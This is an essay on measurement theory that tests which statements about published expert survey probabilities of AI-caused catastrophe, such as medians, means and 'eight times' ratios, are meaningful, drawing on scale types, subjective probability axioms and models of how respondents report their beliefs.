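# Which statements about surveyed AI risk probabilities are meaningful: a measurement-theory test of published expert surveys

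## How measurement theory tests a numerical statement

Organisers of expert surveys on artificial intelligence (AI) often ask for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, then publish a summary of the answers. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which went to AI researchers, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise, experts put the risk about "eight times" as high as did superforecasters, who have a record of high accuracy in short-run forecasting tournaments.

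A person's credence is their degree of belief in a proposition, and their reported probability is the number they write in the survey. It is unclear which facts about credences we describe when we do arithmetic on reported probabilities. Suppose one group reports 8% and another reports 1%. The first probability is eight times the second. If we express the same opinions as odds, p divided by 1 minus p, the ratio is 8.6. If we take the natural logarithms of the odds, −2.44 and −4.60, the ratio is 0.53. All three ratios are calculated correctly, but the arithmetic can't show whether any of them is a fact about the two groups' beliefs. If the choice among probabilities, odds and log-odds is as arbitrary as the choice between inches and centimetres, none of them is. If something about belief singles out one of these scales, the ratio on that scale may be.

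Mathematical psychologists developed representational measurement theory in the second half of the twentieth century, and it provides a way to test whether a numerical statement is meaningful. The theory starts with things people can compare without numbers and shows how much of the arithmetic on the numbers assigned to them also holds for the things themselves.

### From comparisons to numbers

Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, split the task into two problems. The first is to justify assigning numbers at all. They begin with an empirical relational system, which is a set of identifiable things (weights, people, sounds) and some relations among them, such as "is less heavy than". A representation theorem then proves that if the relations meet certain conditions, one can assign numbers to the things so that a familiar relation among the numbers mirrors the relation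 among the things.

Ranking is the simplest case, and Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, gives a recipe for representing a ranking with numbers. Suppose a person ranks some items by preference, with no ties. The first item gets any positive number, say 1. The second gets 1.5 (a half more) if the person prefers it to the first, and 0.5 (half as much) otherwise. An item that falls between two earlier ones gets their average. If this continues for the remaining items, the order of the numbers will match the order of preference. The recipe works only if the preferences form a ranking. If someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea, no numbers can represent those preferences, because tea's number would have to be both higher and lower than milk's. A representation theorem therefore assumes conditions that actual people can fail to meet.

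Mass has more structure, because objects on a two-pan balance can be combined as well as compared. The aim is a function f such that f(a) ≥ f(b) exactly when a is at least as heavy as b, and such that a and b together on one pan get the number f(a) + f(b). Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, list the conditions objects must meet for such a function to exist. The order and grouping of objects on a pan must make no difference. Adding the same object to both pans must not change the comparison. Two copies of an object must outweigh one. The remaining two conditions are harder to check. Enough copies of any object must weigh at least as much as any other object, and whenever a outweighs b, there must be an object light enough that a still outweighs b and that object together.

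The second problem, uniqueness, is to determine which other assignments of numbers would work as well as a given good one. For a ranking, any assignment that keeps the order works. Suppes and Zinnes illustrate this by replacing 1, 3, 5 and 7 with −5, 5, 289 and 993, which have the same order. Mass allows far less choice. Once somebody assigns 1 to a particular lump of metal, an object that balances three copies of the lump must get 3, and an object must get one half if two copies of it balance the lump. Only the choice of lump is open, so any two good assignments differ by a positive multiplier. A uniqueness theorem proves this sort of result. A scale's admissible transformations are the changes of number that leave it representing the same facts equally well, and its scale type is the class of those transformations.

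Suppes and Zinnes point out that the numbers alone don't determine a scale type. One also needs the empirical relations and the numerical relations that represent them. Even for mass, the use of addition is a convention. A physicist could use multiplication to represent combining objects, and the admissible transformations would then be raising to a power instead of multiplying by a constant, with no change in the objects. To determine the scale type of a column of survey percentages, someone therefore has to specify which comparisons among beliefs the percentages represent.

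### Ordinal, interval, ratio and absolute scales

Four scale types cover what the survey claims need.

| Scale type | Admissible transformations | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any strictly increasing function | Mohs hardness of minerals, 1 (softest) to 10 |
| Interval | x becomes ax + b, with a positive | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | x becomes ax, with a positive | Length in metres or feet |
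| Absolute | None except leaving x alone | The number of people in a room |

The list runs from the most freedom in choosing numbers to the least. An ordinal scale preserves only order, an interval scale also preserves ratios of differences, and a ratio scale also has a fixed zero. On an absolute scale, such as a count of people, the unit is fixed too. A further type, the nominal scale, uses numbers only as labels, like those on football shirts, so any one-to-one relabelling is allowed.

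An attribute can move to a stronger type of scale when someone finds a better way to measure it. The Mohs scale orders minerals by which scratches which, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* point out that other hardness tests, such as Brinell's and Vickers's, give ratio scales. So one way of asking people about their beliefs could in principle support only an ordering while another supports more. According to the encyclopedia's main entry, *Measurement in Science*, the psychologist S. S. Stevens eventually put probabilities on absolute scales, along with counts. Whether a person's credence also belongs on an absolute scale is a separate question, and how to interpret all three survey claims depends on the answer.

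### Meaningful, false and badly estimated

Under the definition Suppes and Zinnes adopt, a numerical statement is meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation of the numbers in it.

The statement "today is twice as hot as yesterday", for example, fails the test. If yesterday was 10°C and today is 20°C, the statement is true in Celsius. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 50° and 68°, and 68 is only 1.36 times 50, so the statement is false, even though both scales are equally valid. Converting between the scales changes each temperature x to ax + b, so the ratio x/y becomes (ax + b)/(ay + b), which equals x/y only if b is zero or the two temperatures are equal.

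Subtracting one temperature from another cancels b, so the ratio of two temperature differences is the same in Fahrenheit and Celsius. In an example from Suppes and Zinnes, three successive days reach 60°F, 79°F and 99°F. The first rise is 19 degrees and the second is 20, a ratio of 0.95. In Celsius the rises are about 10.6 and 11.1 degrees, and the ratio is still 0.95. "The first rise was 95% as large as the second" therefore passes the test, although it's a ratio statement about an interval scale.

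Whether a numerical statement is meaningful depends on both the scale type and the whole statement, so the test cannot be reduced to a list of banned operations. It is meaningful to say that the sum of two masses exceeds a third mass, but not that the sum of two Celsius temperatures exceeds a third, because moving the zero can reverse the comparison. It is still meaningful to say that January's mean maximum temperature was higher than February's, even though computing a mean involves adding temperatures.

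Means and medians behave differently on ordinal scales, which matters for the 5% and the 14.4%. For example, if three people in group A score 1, 1 and 25 and three in group B score 4, 9 and 9, group A has the higher mean, 9 against 7.3. If the scores are only ordinal, they can be replaced by their square roots, which keep the same order. The scores are then 1, 1 and 5 in group A and 2, 3 and 3 in group B, and group B has the higher mean, 2.7 against 2.3. Group B has the higher median both before the change, 9 against 1, and after it, 3 against 1. Stevens (1946) explained in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that the case at the median stays at the median under any transformation that preserves order, whereas an item at the mean is sure to stay there only under linear ones. He added that finding a percentile by interpolating between scores already assumes more than order.

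That result guarantees only that the same person stays in the middle. The number attached to that person still changes from 9 to 3. On an ordinal scale, "group B's median is higher than group A's" is therefore meaningful, but "group B's median is 9" isn't, unless somebody ties 9 to something outside the scale. Suppes and Zinnes make the same point with "Stendhal weighed 150", which has no clear content without a unit. Naming a unit fixes this because a weight in grams is a ratio to a standard object, and ratios of mass are invariant. Naming the scale helps much less with temperature. "Today's Fahrenheit reading is 1.36 times yesterday's" is definitely true, but it describes the weather relative to an arbitrary choice. They argue that if Fahrenheit weren't arbitrary, some meteorological experiment would distinguish it from Celsius, and that the idea of such an experiment is absurd. The corresponding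 idea isn't obviously absurd for belief, because there might be an experiment that singles out probabilities over odds.

A statement can pass this test and still be false or badly estimated. "A mouse weighs more than an elephant" is meaningful because it is false in grams, ounces and every other unit. A worn bathroom scale gives poor evidence about which of two people is heavier, but the question has an answer, which a better scale would give. Stevens separated scale type from precision because a scale of any type can be biased or imprecise. In a survey, a low response rate or an unrepresentative sample is a problem of estimation, which a larger or better sample can reduce. But a better sample can't make a meaningless statement meaningful, just as more thermometers wouldn't help with "twice as hot".

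A statement is "meaningless" in this technical sense if its truth, as worded, depends on somebody's choice of numbers. People can still understand it, as they do the sentence about today's heat, and a similar statement often passes the test. Suppes and Zinnes allow that invariance may be only a necessary condition of meaningfulness, and that some sciences may need to add other requirements.

### How the test developed

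The charge of meaninglessness comes from a dispute over whether human sensation could be measured. The British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider the question in 1932. For its final report, in 1940, the committee argued over the sone scale, a loudness scale that Stevens had helped create. One member held that any law relating sensation to stimulus "is not merely false but is in fact meaningless" until someone gave a meaning to the addition of sensations. Stevens replied in 1946 by broadening the definition of measurement to any assignment of numerals to things according to rules. He held that the useful question was which kind of scale the rules produced, and he paired each kind with suitable statistics, medians for ordinal scales and means for interval scales and above.

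In a separate tradition going back to Hermann von Helmholtz in 1887, researchers had been looking for the axioms that make numerical measurement possible. Diez, in a history of the field, says the two traditions joined with a 1951 paper by the philosopher Patrick Suppes. Suppes and Zinnes published the first comprehensive survey in 1963, and Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky followed in 1971 with the first volume of *Foundations of Measurement*, still the standard treatise.

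Later theorists were more careful than Stevens on a point that bears on belief. He tied an interval scale to an operation for judging intervals equal, which raises the question of how anyone knows that two intervals are "really" equal. Suppes and Zinnes instead ask whether all the assignments that fit the comparisons are linear transformations of one another. A mathematician can answer that with a proof, even if no subject ever judges an interval directly. But Williams (2021), in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*, reports that most researchers and students in psychology learn the older version, with Stevens's four levels and his rules about statistics.

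### The football numbers

Statisticians objected to those rules almost at once. The best-known objection is a two-page story, Lord's *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953). In it, a retired professor who believes that test scores must not be averaged sells shirt numbers to the university's football teams from a vending machine. The freshman team buys 1,600 of them and complains that they are too low. The professor consults a statistician, who averages the machine's entire stock. The mean is 54.3 and the standard deviation 16.0, while the freshmen's numbers average 50.3. The shortfall of 4 is a quarter of a standard deviation, and multiplying by the square root of 1,600 gives a test statistic of 10. By an inequality that holds for a population of any shape, chance would produce a value that large less than once in a hundred times. The professor protests that shirt numbers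 are only labels, and the statistician answers that this makes no difference to the calculation. The professor then draws about a billion fresh samples, and only two of them have means as far from 54.3 as the freshmen's. Somebody had tampered with the machine, and the statistician had reached a sound conclusion through a calculation that Stevens's rules forbid.

Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, extended the criticism, partly because software writers had begun building Stevens's rules into statistics packages. They describe a reception where guests receive raffle tickets numbered from 1 in order of arrival. Ticket 126 wins. One guest compares the number with her own, using it as a label, then doubts that 126 people are there, using it as a count. Another guest, holding 56, concludes that he came too early to win, which uses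 only the order. All three readings are correct. Velleman and Wilkinson infer that scale type isn't a fixed property of data and depends partly on the question being asked. An analyst who settles the type in advance and uses it to choose which patterns to look for will miss others.

The reply to Lord is that his statistician's conclusion is about the machine, not the players. Bennett (1954), in *On the Statistical Mistreatment of Index Numbers*, saw most of this early. He pointed out that if the shirts carried arbitrary symbols instead of numerals, they would still tell the players apart, but the significance test would make no sense. Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, argue that the test measures the machine's bias towards low numbers. Drawing alternately from two machines gives a combined machine whose mean lies halfway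 between theirs. They show that any other numerical measure of the bias that respects this operation must be a linear transformation of the mean. The bias therefore sits on an interval scale, and Stevens himself would have permitted the test. They advise researchers to ask whether their inferences are valid instead of whether a statistic is admissible. They also note that Lord conceded much of this in 1954, when he recommended nonparametric methods to anyone who wants a conclusion about an ordinal property to hold whatever the choice of scale.

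I'm

 about 5% sure it will happen, a respondent might say, and that remark is about a belief, whereas the 5 in the survey's spreadsheet is a typed numeral. The reply to Lord applies to this difference directly. Anyone may average the typed numerals, and "the answers had a mean of 14.4" is a plain fact about a list. "Researchers' credence averages 14.4%" is a conclusion about an attribute of people, as is "experts believe in the danger eight times as strongly". Conclusions of that kind have to pass the invariance test, however the analyst arrived at them.

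Velleman and Wilkinson accept something close to this. They want analysts to explore the data freely and, once they reach a conclusion, to check whether the data could reasonably have the scale it requires. They therefore disagree with measurement theory mostly about when to check the scale. The timing hardly matters for published survey claims, because the conclusions have already been drawn.

Their complaint about strictness is stronger. Following the statistician John Tukey, they point out that an instrument with small calibration errors doesn't give a true interval scale, and that treating its readings as mere ranks would discard most of the information in them. Suppes and Zinnes had already sketched an answer. They count a scale as approximately interval if the permitted assignments of numbers never differ by more than some small amount, and they replace exact statements with ones that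 allow a margin. A claim of "eight times" could then fail the exact test but still be meaningful as "somewhere between six and ten times". But someone would first have to show that the distortion between credence and report is that small.

Velleman and Wilkinson also ask where percentages belong in Stevens's scheme, since percentages are bounded at both ends and their zero can't be shifted. The percentage of cars with eight cylinders is easy to place because it is one count divided by another, which leaves no unit to choose. A researcher who enters 5% for the chance of human extinction hasn't counted anything, so if that percentage has a fixed unit, something other than counting must fix it.

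## What kind of scale a degree of belief has

Comparisons of lumps of metal on a balance are enough to give mass a ratio scale, even though nobody counts anything. The corresponding comparisons for belief are ones such as "more confident that it will rain tomorrow than that it will snow". If a person's comparisons determine only a ranking, "eight times as likely" is no more meaningful than "twice as hot". If they determine probabilities, the phrase could describe a fact about that person.

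### De Finetti's conditions

Treat an event as a set of possible outcomes, so that "A or B" is the set of outcomes in either. In 1931 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti looked for conditions that a person's comparisons must meet if some assignment of probabilities is to put all the events in the same order. Elliott (2020), in *Comparativism and the Measurement of Partial Belief*, gives them in modern form:

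- The person can compare any two events, and the comparisons are transitive. Someone at least as confident in A as in B, and in B as in C, is at least as confident in A as in C.
- The person is more confident that some outcome or other will occur than that none will.
- The person is at least as confident in any event as in an impossible one.
- If C has no outcome in common with A or with B, the person is at least as confident in A as in B exactly when they are at least as confident in "A or C" as in "B or C".

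The last and most important condition is that someone who thinks Ann is likelier than Ben to win an election must also think "Ann or Cal" is likelier than "Ben or Cal". This is like the rule that adding equal weights to both pans of a balance doesn't change which side is heavier.

Any ranking that comes from probabilities meets all four conditions, but in 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg showed that a ranking can meet all four and still match no probabilities. A counterexample needs at least five outcomes. In one, the outcomes a, b, c, d and e have weights 39, 9, 20, 29 and 60, and all 32 events are first ranked by total weight. The event {a, b, d} weighs 77, its complement {c, e} weighs 80, and no other event falls between them. Swapping those two events and leaving the rest of the ranking unchanged gives the counterexample. Transitivity still holds because the swapped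 events are adjacent, and so does the fourth condition, because together they contain all five outcomes and none is left to add to both.

But no probabilities fit the new ranking. It still places {a} above {b, d}, {c, d} above {a, b}, and {b, e} above {a, d}. If probabilities matched it, adding these three inequalities and cancelling the terms common to both sides would make {c, e} more probable than {a, b, d}. But the swap reversed that comparison, so the new ranking places {a, b, d} above {c, e}.

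The logician Dana Scott published a simpler version of the repair in 1964, which Elliott (2024), in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, explains in terms of balanced lists. Two lists of events are balanced if they are equally long and, whatever happens, the same number of events come true on each. Suppose the events are paired in order, and in every pair but the last a person is at least as confident in the first list's event as in the second's. Then in the last pair they must be at least as confident in the second list's event as in the first's. If this condition replaces de Finetti's fourth condition, a ranking of finitely many events matches some probability assignment if and only if it meets all the conditions.

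No survey respondent checks their opinions against every pair of balanced lists, and people break simpler rules too. Suppose a respondent is more confident in human extinction than in a catastrophe that the survey defines to include extinction. No probabilities match that ranking, because an event can't be more probable than another event that contains it. Elliott considers this a serious limit on any theory that derives numbers from rankings, because ordinary people often miss logical connections yet still seem to believe some things much more strongly than others.

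### One order, many probabilities

Even a ranking that matches one set of probabilities may match others too. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal are the only candidates, and consider two ways of assigning each a probability of winning.

| Event | First assignment | Second assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Ann or Ben wins | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Ann or Cal wins | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Ben or Cal wins | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Ann wins | 0.40 | 0.45 |
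| Ben wins | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Cal wins | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both columns fall from top to bottom, so both assignments represent the same ranking. But Ann is 1.14 times as likely to win as Ben in the first and 1.5 times as likely in the second. Any probabilities represent the ranking as long as Ann's is above Ben's, Ben's is above Cal's, Cal's is above zero and Ann's is below one half. "Ann is at least twice as likely to win as Cal" is false on both assignments in the table but true on 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, so it has no definite truth value given only the ranking. "Ann's chance is below 50%" is true on every permitted assignment, because it restates that the person is more confident that Ann will lose than that she will win.

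The person has compared too few events. Suppose they also think about four tosses of a fair coin and are equally confident in each of the sixteen possible sequences. The chance of getting one of any seven chosen sequences is then 7/16, or 0.4375. Someone with the first assignment is less confident that Ann will win than that one of the seven will come up, and someone with the second is more confident, so this one extra comparison distinguishes the two assignments. With ten tosses, comparisons of this kind narrow Ann's probability down to within about a thousandth.

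Leonard Savage, the statistician whose 1954 book founded much of modern decision theory, turned this into a general condition. Whenever a person is more confident in A than in B, they must be able to divide all the possibilities into finitely many pieces, each so unlikely that they would still be more confident in A if it were added to B. Together with de Finetti's conditions, this leaves exactly one probability assignment. Savage defended the condition on the grounds that one can always imagine another coin toss. In 1964 Cesáreo Villegas derived a unique assignment in a different way. He required that every event in which the person has any confidence split into smaller events in which they also have some. He also required continuity, meaning that if the person considers no event in a growing sequence more likely than B, they don't consider the union of those events more likely than B either.

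Conditions like these require infinitely many events, and theorists usually defend them as convenient rather than as demands of rationality. Comparisons of confidence can determine unique probabilities without them. If someone is equally confident in each of the six faces of a fair die, each face must have probability 1/6. Elliott gives a less uniform example with four outcomes, in which someone is as confident in the first as in the other three combined, as confident in the second as in the last two combined, and equally confident in the last two. The probabilities can only be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

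### Probabilities, odds and a scale from 1 to 10

Where such a condition holds, belief is much like mass, in that any two additive assignments differ only by a positive multiplier. Requiring the certain event to get 1 fixes the multiplier, so only one assignment remains and the scale is absolute.

Certainty is a natural unit for degrees of belief, whereas the metre is an arbitrary unit of length. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, does treat the range from 0 to 1 as a convention of representation, since people could have agreed to use 0 to 100. But "a probability of 5%" means one twentieth of certainty whichever range the survey form uses. The word "probability" already implies the unit, so the phrase has a definite content that "Stendhal weighed 150" lacked.

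Using addition is a deeper convention, as it is for mass. Elliott gives the example of a multiplicative scale of length, on which one metre is 2 units, two metres are 4 and four metres are 16.

Odds are an alternative of this kind. They put events in the same order as probabilities, but the odds of two events that can't both happen don't add. If the events have odds x and y, the odds that one or the other happens are (x + y + 2xy)/(1 − xy). For example, two such events with probability 1/4 each have odds of 1/3, and the formula gives combined odds of 1, which is a probability of 1/2. Anyone who uses this formula instead of addition can represent a person's beliefs by odds without losing any information.

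Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, drew a sceptical conclusion from a similar example, in which the scale runs from 1 to 10 and each event gets nine times its probability plus one. If two events can't both happen, one adds their numbers and subtracts 1 to get the number for one or the other happening. The decision rule changes as well. A ticket worth 100 if an event with probability 0.08 happens, and nothing otherwise, has an expected value of 8. On Zynda's scale the event has the number 1.72, so one multiplies 100 by 1.72 and then subtracts the 100, which gives 72. That is nine times the expected value, and the factor is the same for every gamble, so the two rules recommend the same choices. Zynda suggested that only what the two scales share is real, and that degree of belief is therefore purely ordinal.

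Elliott replies that this argument proves too much, because the same reasoning could also strip length of its ratios. The two scales share ratios of differences as well as order, but someone could add a third scale that destroys those ratios, with a third decision rule to compensate. One has to fix the combination rule before asking which statements are invariant. With the ordinary expected-value rule fixed, any change to the belief numbers that alters their ratios also alters some of the predicted choices.

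This settles part of the puzzle about opinions of 8% and 1%, at least when one person holds both. Their ratio is 8 in probabilities, 8.6 in odds and 1.58 on Zynda's scale, and these numbers don't contradict each other. If a person considers one event eight times as probable as another, they are as confident in it as they are that one of eight mutually exclusive events will happen, each as likely as the less probable event. On the additive scale, which is probability, this relation has the number 8. The 8.6 is also correct if it is stated as a ratio of odds.

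### What could make a ratio of confidence real

The account of "eight times" just given belongs to comparativism, the view that comparisons of confidence are basic and that numerical degrees of belief summarise them. Stefánsson (2016) defended a version on which comparative beliefs are psychologically real and numerical degrees aren't. Critics challenged comparativists to explain how, if only comparisons are real, somebody could be twice as confident in one thing as in another.

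Stefánsson's answer uses duplicates, a method with a long history in measurement theory. Elliott (2020), in *‘Ramseyfying’ Probabilistic Comparativism*, compares it to counting copies of an object on a balance. For belief, the duplicates are mutually exclusive events in which the person is equally confident. If Ann's chance of winning matches the chance of drawing one of eight particular balls from twenty, and Cal's matches the chance of drawing one of five, Ann is 8/5 as likely to win as Cal. Stefánsson later accepted that this rules out Zynda's 1-to-10 scale as a measure of belief, because that scale doesn't preserve ratios.

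Elliott's main objection is that the duplicates may not exist. He imagines Sally, who has ruled out every possibility but two and is much more confident in one than in the other. Her friend has the same two left but is only slightly more confident in the same one. They rank every event alike, so a strict comparativist has to say that their beliefs are the same. A comparativist can answer that the apparent difference is an illusion, like the one that makes "twice as hot" sound sensible.

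So Elliott adds a case in which the difference affects behaviour. Sally is as confident in outcome 3 as in outcomes 1 and 2 together, and more confident in 2 than in 1. She can take a bet that loses two units if outcome 1 occurs and gains one unit if outcome 2 occurs. By the expected-value rule, she should accept only if she is more than twice as confident in 2 as in 1. Her ranking of the outcomes is the same either way. If she accepts on Monday and declines the same bet on Tuesday, the obvious explanation is that the ratio of her confidence in 2 to her confidence in 1 changed.

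These cases are a problem for comparativism as a theory of what belief is, but they matter less for surveys. People who answer questions about AI can also think about coins and balls, so they have plenty of duplicates, even if they rarely use them. A third case of Elliott's causes trouble even where duplicates are plentiful. After reading sceptical philosophy, Sally is no longer certain of anything, even logical truths. Her degree of belief in each event is now 0.98 times the old probability plus 0.01. She would rather have $90 than a gamble that pays $100 if a logical truth holds and costs her $1,000 if it doesn't, because at 99% confidence the gamble is worth only $89. Her ranking of events and the duplicates are the same as before, so on the comparativist account her beliefs haven't changed, but Elliott thinks they have.

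He prefers an approach from a 1931 essay by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, which derives the numbers from how beliefs and desires combine to produce choices. Ramsey's procedure starts with an event for which a person is indifferent between getting the better of two prizes if the event happens and getting it if the event doesn't happen. The person must then be exactly as confident that the event will happen as that it won't. Bets on such events show which prizes lie halfway between others in value, and repeating this builds a scale of value. This is only an interval scale, because its zero and unit are arbitrary, like those of Celsius.

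A degree of belief is measured as a ratio of differences in value. The value of a ticket that gives the best prize if some event happens, and the worst prize otherwise, lies somewhere between the values of the two prizes, and its position there gives the person's degree of belief in the event. If the worst prize is at 0, the best at 100 and the ticket at 5, the degree of belief is 5%. If an analyst instead put the worst prize at 30 and the best at 230, the ticket would be at 40, and (40 − 30)/(230 − 30) is again 5%. The arbitrary zero and unit cancel, as they did in the ratio of two rises in temperature. For this reason, Elliott calls confidence a dimensionless quantity and compares it to a Mach number, which gives an aircraft's speed as a multiple of the speed of sound and is the same in miles and kilometres.

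The procedure assumes that the prizes are worth as much to the person if the event happens as if it doesn't. That assumption fails for human extinction, because no prize keeps its value for someone who is dead, so nobody could learn a researcher's credence in extinction by offering that bet. Elliott separates what the numbers mean from how anyone finds them out, and his theory addresses only the first. A similar distinction handles the case of a Buddhist monk who is indifferent between all outcomes and so has no preferences for the procedure to use. The monk's beliefs would still have their usual effects on choice if he came to care about something. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help someone designing a questionnaire.

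Elliott's *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* supports the approach with a theorem. Elliott argues that there are possible conditions under which two measures of a person's confidence mean the same thing if and only if they agree on all ratios, and that the explanation lies at least partly in how confidence relates to preference. Elliott doesn't claim that ratios are always meaningful, or that preferences are always needed to explain why they are.

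The proof starts with two separate relations, the person's preferences among acts and their comparisons of confidence. If these relations satisfy eight conditions, exactly one probability assignment fits both. The preferences mostly determine that assignment, through rates of exchange. If a person is indifferent between receiving one unit of value if outcome 1 occurs and three units if outcome 3 occurs, they must be three times as confident in outcome 1 as in outcome 3.

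Elliott then gives three assignments of probability to three outcomes: 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6; then 4/8, 3/8 and 1/8; then 5/10, 4/10 and 1/10. All three rank every event identically. Comparisons of conditional confidence, such as "more confident in A given B than in C given D", distinguish the first assignment from the other two, but don't distinguish those two from each other. The rates of exchange differ in all three, since one unit on outcome 1 trades for three units on outcome 3 under the first assignment, four under the second and five under the third. In such cases the ratios are real, but the comparisons of confidence can't account for them.

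The conditions are demanding, since they include an event that the person thinks exactly as likely as not and consequences spaced at equal intervals of value. Elliott says a person could meet them, but warns against reading them as a description of real people or as rules of rationality. A comparativist could reply by adding more events to compare, but Elliott answers that they would need an independent reason to think the extra comparisons always exist.

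Both schools allow that ratios among a person's own credences can be meaningful if that person has a settled opinion about AI and can compare it with coin tosses, but they disagree about why.

### Comparing one person with another

The arguments so far don't justify saying that one researcher is more confident than another. Measuring two people separately gives two scales, and these arguments fix each person's scale using only that person's beliefs.

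Stefánsson proposed joining two people's scales at the ends, by assuming that any two rational people are equally confident in a logical truth and equally confident in a contradiction. One can then compare how far down from the top each person places an event, as a share of the whole distance. Elliott (2022), in *What Is ‘Real’ in Interpersonal Comparisons of Confidence*, objects that the comparison depends entirely on the assumption. In a parody of the argument, he sets the mass and volume of a finite universe to 1, and the mass and volume of nothing at all to 0. Both quantities add up in the same way. If we also assume that the universe has "as much mass as volume", it follows that one stone's mass may exceed another stone's volume. That is nonsense, so matching the endpoints of two scales doesn't show that they measure the same thing.

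We can't tell from the numbers alone whether one person is more confident than another, either. If one person gives an event a probability of 0.5 and another is certain of it, the second seems more confident. But if we put only the first person on Zynda's scale, which converts a probability p to 9p + 1, the first person's number becomes 5.5 while the second's stays at 1, and the order reverses. Ruling this out requires a reason to rescale both people together.

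Elliott's explanation is that confidence is dimensionless. On his view, each person's degree of belief is a ratio between differences in value to that person. The units of value cancel within each ratio, so we can compare two people's ratios without knowing whether a prize means more to one than to the other. Physicists do the same when they compare a substance's refractive index with its relative density, although these measure different properties. Comparing degrees of belief is also useful because, other things equal, the person with the higher ratio will be more willing to bet.

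It does depend on the decision rule. Elliott mentions the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, in which people apply their own risk function to a probability before using it to weight outcomes. A cautious person might weight a 50% chance as if it were 25%. The ratio of value differences then gives the weight, and recovering the probability requires knowing the person's risk function.

A reference draw is a more practical way to measure confidence. A researcher puts twenty balls in an urn, marks one, and asks a person whether they are more confident in the event or in drawing the marked ball. The researcher then changes the number of marked balls, or uses a bigger urn, until the person can't choose. Because the balls are interchangeable, the urn provides the rich set of comparisons that Savage's condition requires. It also gives different people a common standard. If Maria is as confident in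 an event as in drawing one of eight marked balls from a hundred, and Tom is as confident in it as in drawing a single marked ball from a hundred, then eight and one are counts of balls, and rescaling either person's beliefs can't change them.

Going from the counts to "Maria is more confident than Tom" still requires the premise that people who agree the draw is fair have the same confidence in it. Elliott's parody could be aimed at that premise too, but it seems easier to accept than matching two scales only at their endpoints. Maria and Tom have the same information about the urn, would presumably pay attention to the same things when betting on it, and can check each other's understanding by counting. Two laboratories that weigh objects against copies of the same kilogram rely on a similar premise. Anyone who rejects the premise about confidence can still say that Maria's opinion matches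 a draw with more marked balls than Tom's does, and most readers of a survey want little more than that.

The method works only if people can compare the event with a draw from an urn, and some people may have no single credence for the draw to match. Very unlikely events also require a large urn.

### From credence to report

If credences are on an absolute scale and comparable between people, the remaining doubt is whether respondents report them accurately. It's reasonable to assume that people write a higher number when they are more confident, but it is a much stronger assumption that the number equals the credence. A respondent may avoid writing 0 or use "5%" to mean "unlikely", and experiments have found that the format of the question can change the answers. Let r = f(c), where r is the reported number, c is the credence and f is some strictly increasing function. Three assumptions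 about f cover the cases that matter for published surveys.

**Private distortion** allows each respondent a different, unknown f. Suppose Maria reports 8% and Tom reports 1%. If Maria reports the square root of her credence and Tom reports the square of his, her credence is 0.64% and his is 10%, so hers is lower even though she reported the higher number. Under this assumption, no comparison between different people's credences is meaningful, including comparisons between the medians of two groups. Each respondent's own answers can still be compared with each other, provided that the same f lies behind them. If Maria gives extinction a lower number than some other event, for example, she is less confident in it. An analyst can then count how many respondents rank the two events that way, or how many raised their answer between two surveys.

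Someone who thinks that credences are only ordinal, and that nothing links one person's credences to another's, gets the same short list. On this view, any strictly increasing change to one person's numbers represents that person equally well, and there is no true credence behind the report.

**Shared distortion** assumes that everyone has the same unknown f. Maria is then more confident than Tom, because the same increasing function can't reverse their order. We can also compare groups by their medians, at least when each median is one respondent's answer and not the midpoint between two. Ratios are still not meaningful, because they depend on f. If everyone reports the square root of their credence, reports of 8% and 1% correspond to credences of 0.64% and 0.01%, a ratio of 64. If everyone reports the square, they correspond to 28% and 10%, a ratio of 2.8.

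Comparisons of means are not meaningful either, for the same reason as on ordinal scales. If the two groups of scores in the ordinal-scale example were percentages, and everyone had written the square of their credence, group A would have the higher mean report even though group B had the higher mean credence. A comparison of means is safe only when one group is at least as high as the other at every percentile, because then no increasing f can reverse it.

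**A shared probability scale** assumes that r equals c for everyone, with credences on one common scale. No rescaling is allowed.

| Statement about credences | Private distortion | Shared distortion | Shared probability scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most respondents think event A likelier than event B | Meaningful | Meaningful | Meaningful |
| More respondents became more confident than less | Meaningful if each f is stable over time | Meaningful if f is stable over time | Meaningful |
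| One respondent is more confident than another | Not meaningful | Meaningful | Meaningful |
| One group's median is higher than another's | Not meaningful | Meaningful | Meaningful |
| One group's mean is higher than another's | Not meaningful | Not meaningful in general | Meaningful |
| The median is 5% | Not meaningful | Not meaningful | Meaningful |
| One credence is eight times another | Not meaningful | Not meaningful | Meaningful |

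The assumptions get stronger from left to right, so a statement that is meaningful under private distortion is meaningful under all three. Some statements that fail under private distortion can be made meaningful by asking respondents to compare the event with a reference draw. Suppose a survey asks whether extinction is at least as likely as drawing the one marked ball from a set of twenty. Respondents write no percentage for f to distort, so "Half the respondents think extinction at least as likely as that draw" is meaningful even under private distortion.

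None of the three accounts for rounding. If a respondent writes 5% for any credence between 3% and 7%, their f is flat over that range, so equal reports needn't mean equal credences. A higher report from the same person still indicates a higher credence, but a count of people whose opinions stayed the same is unreliable.

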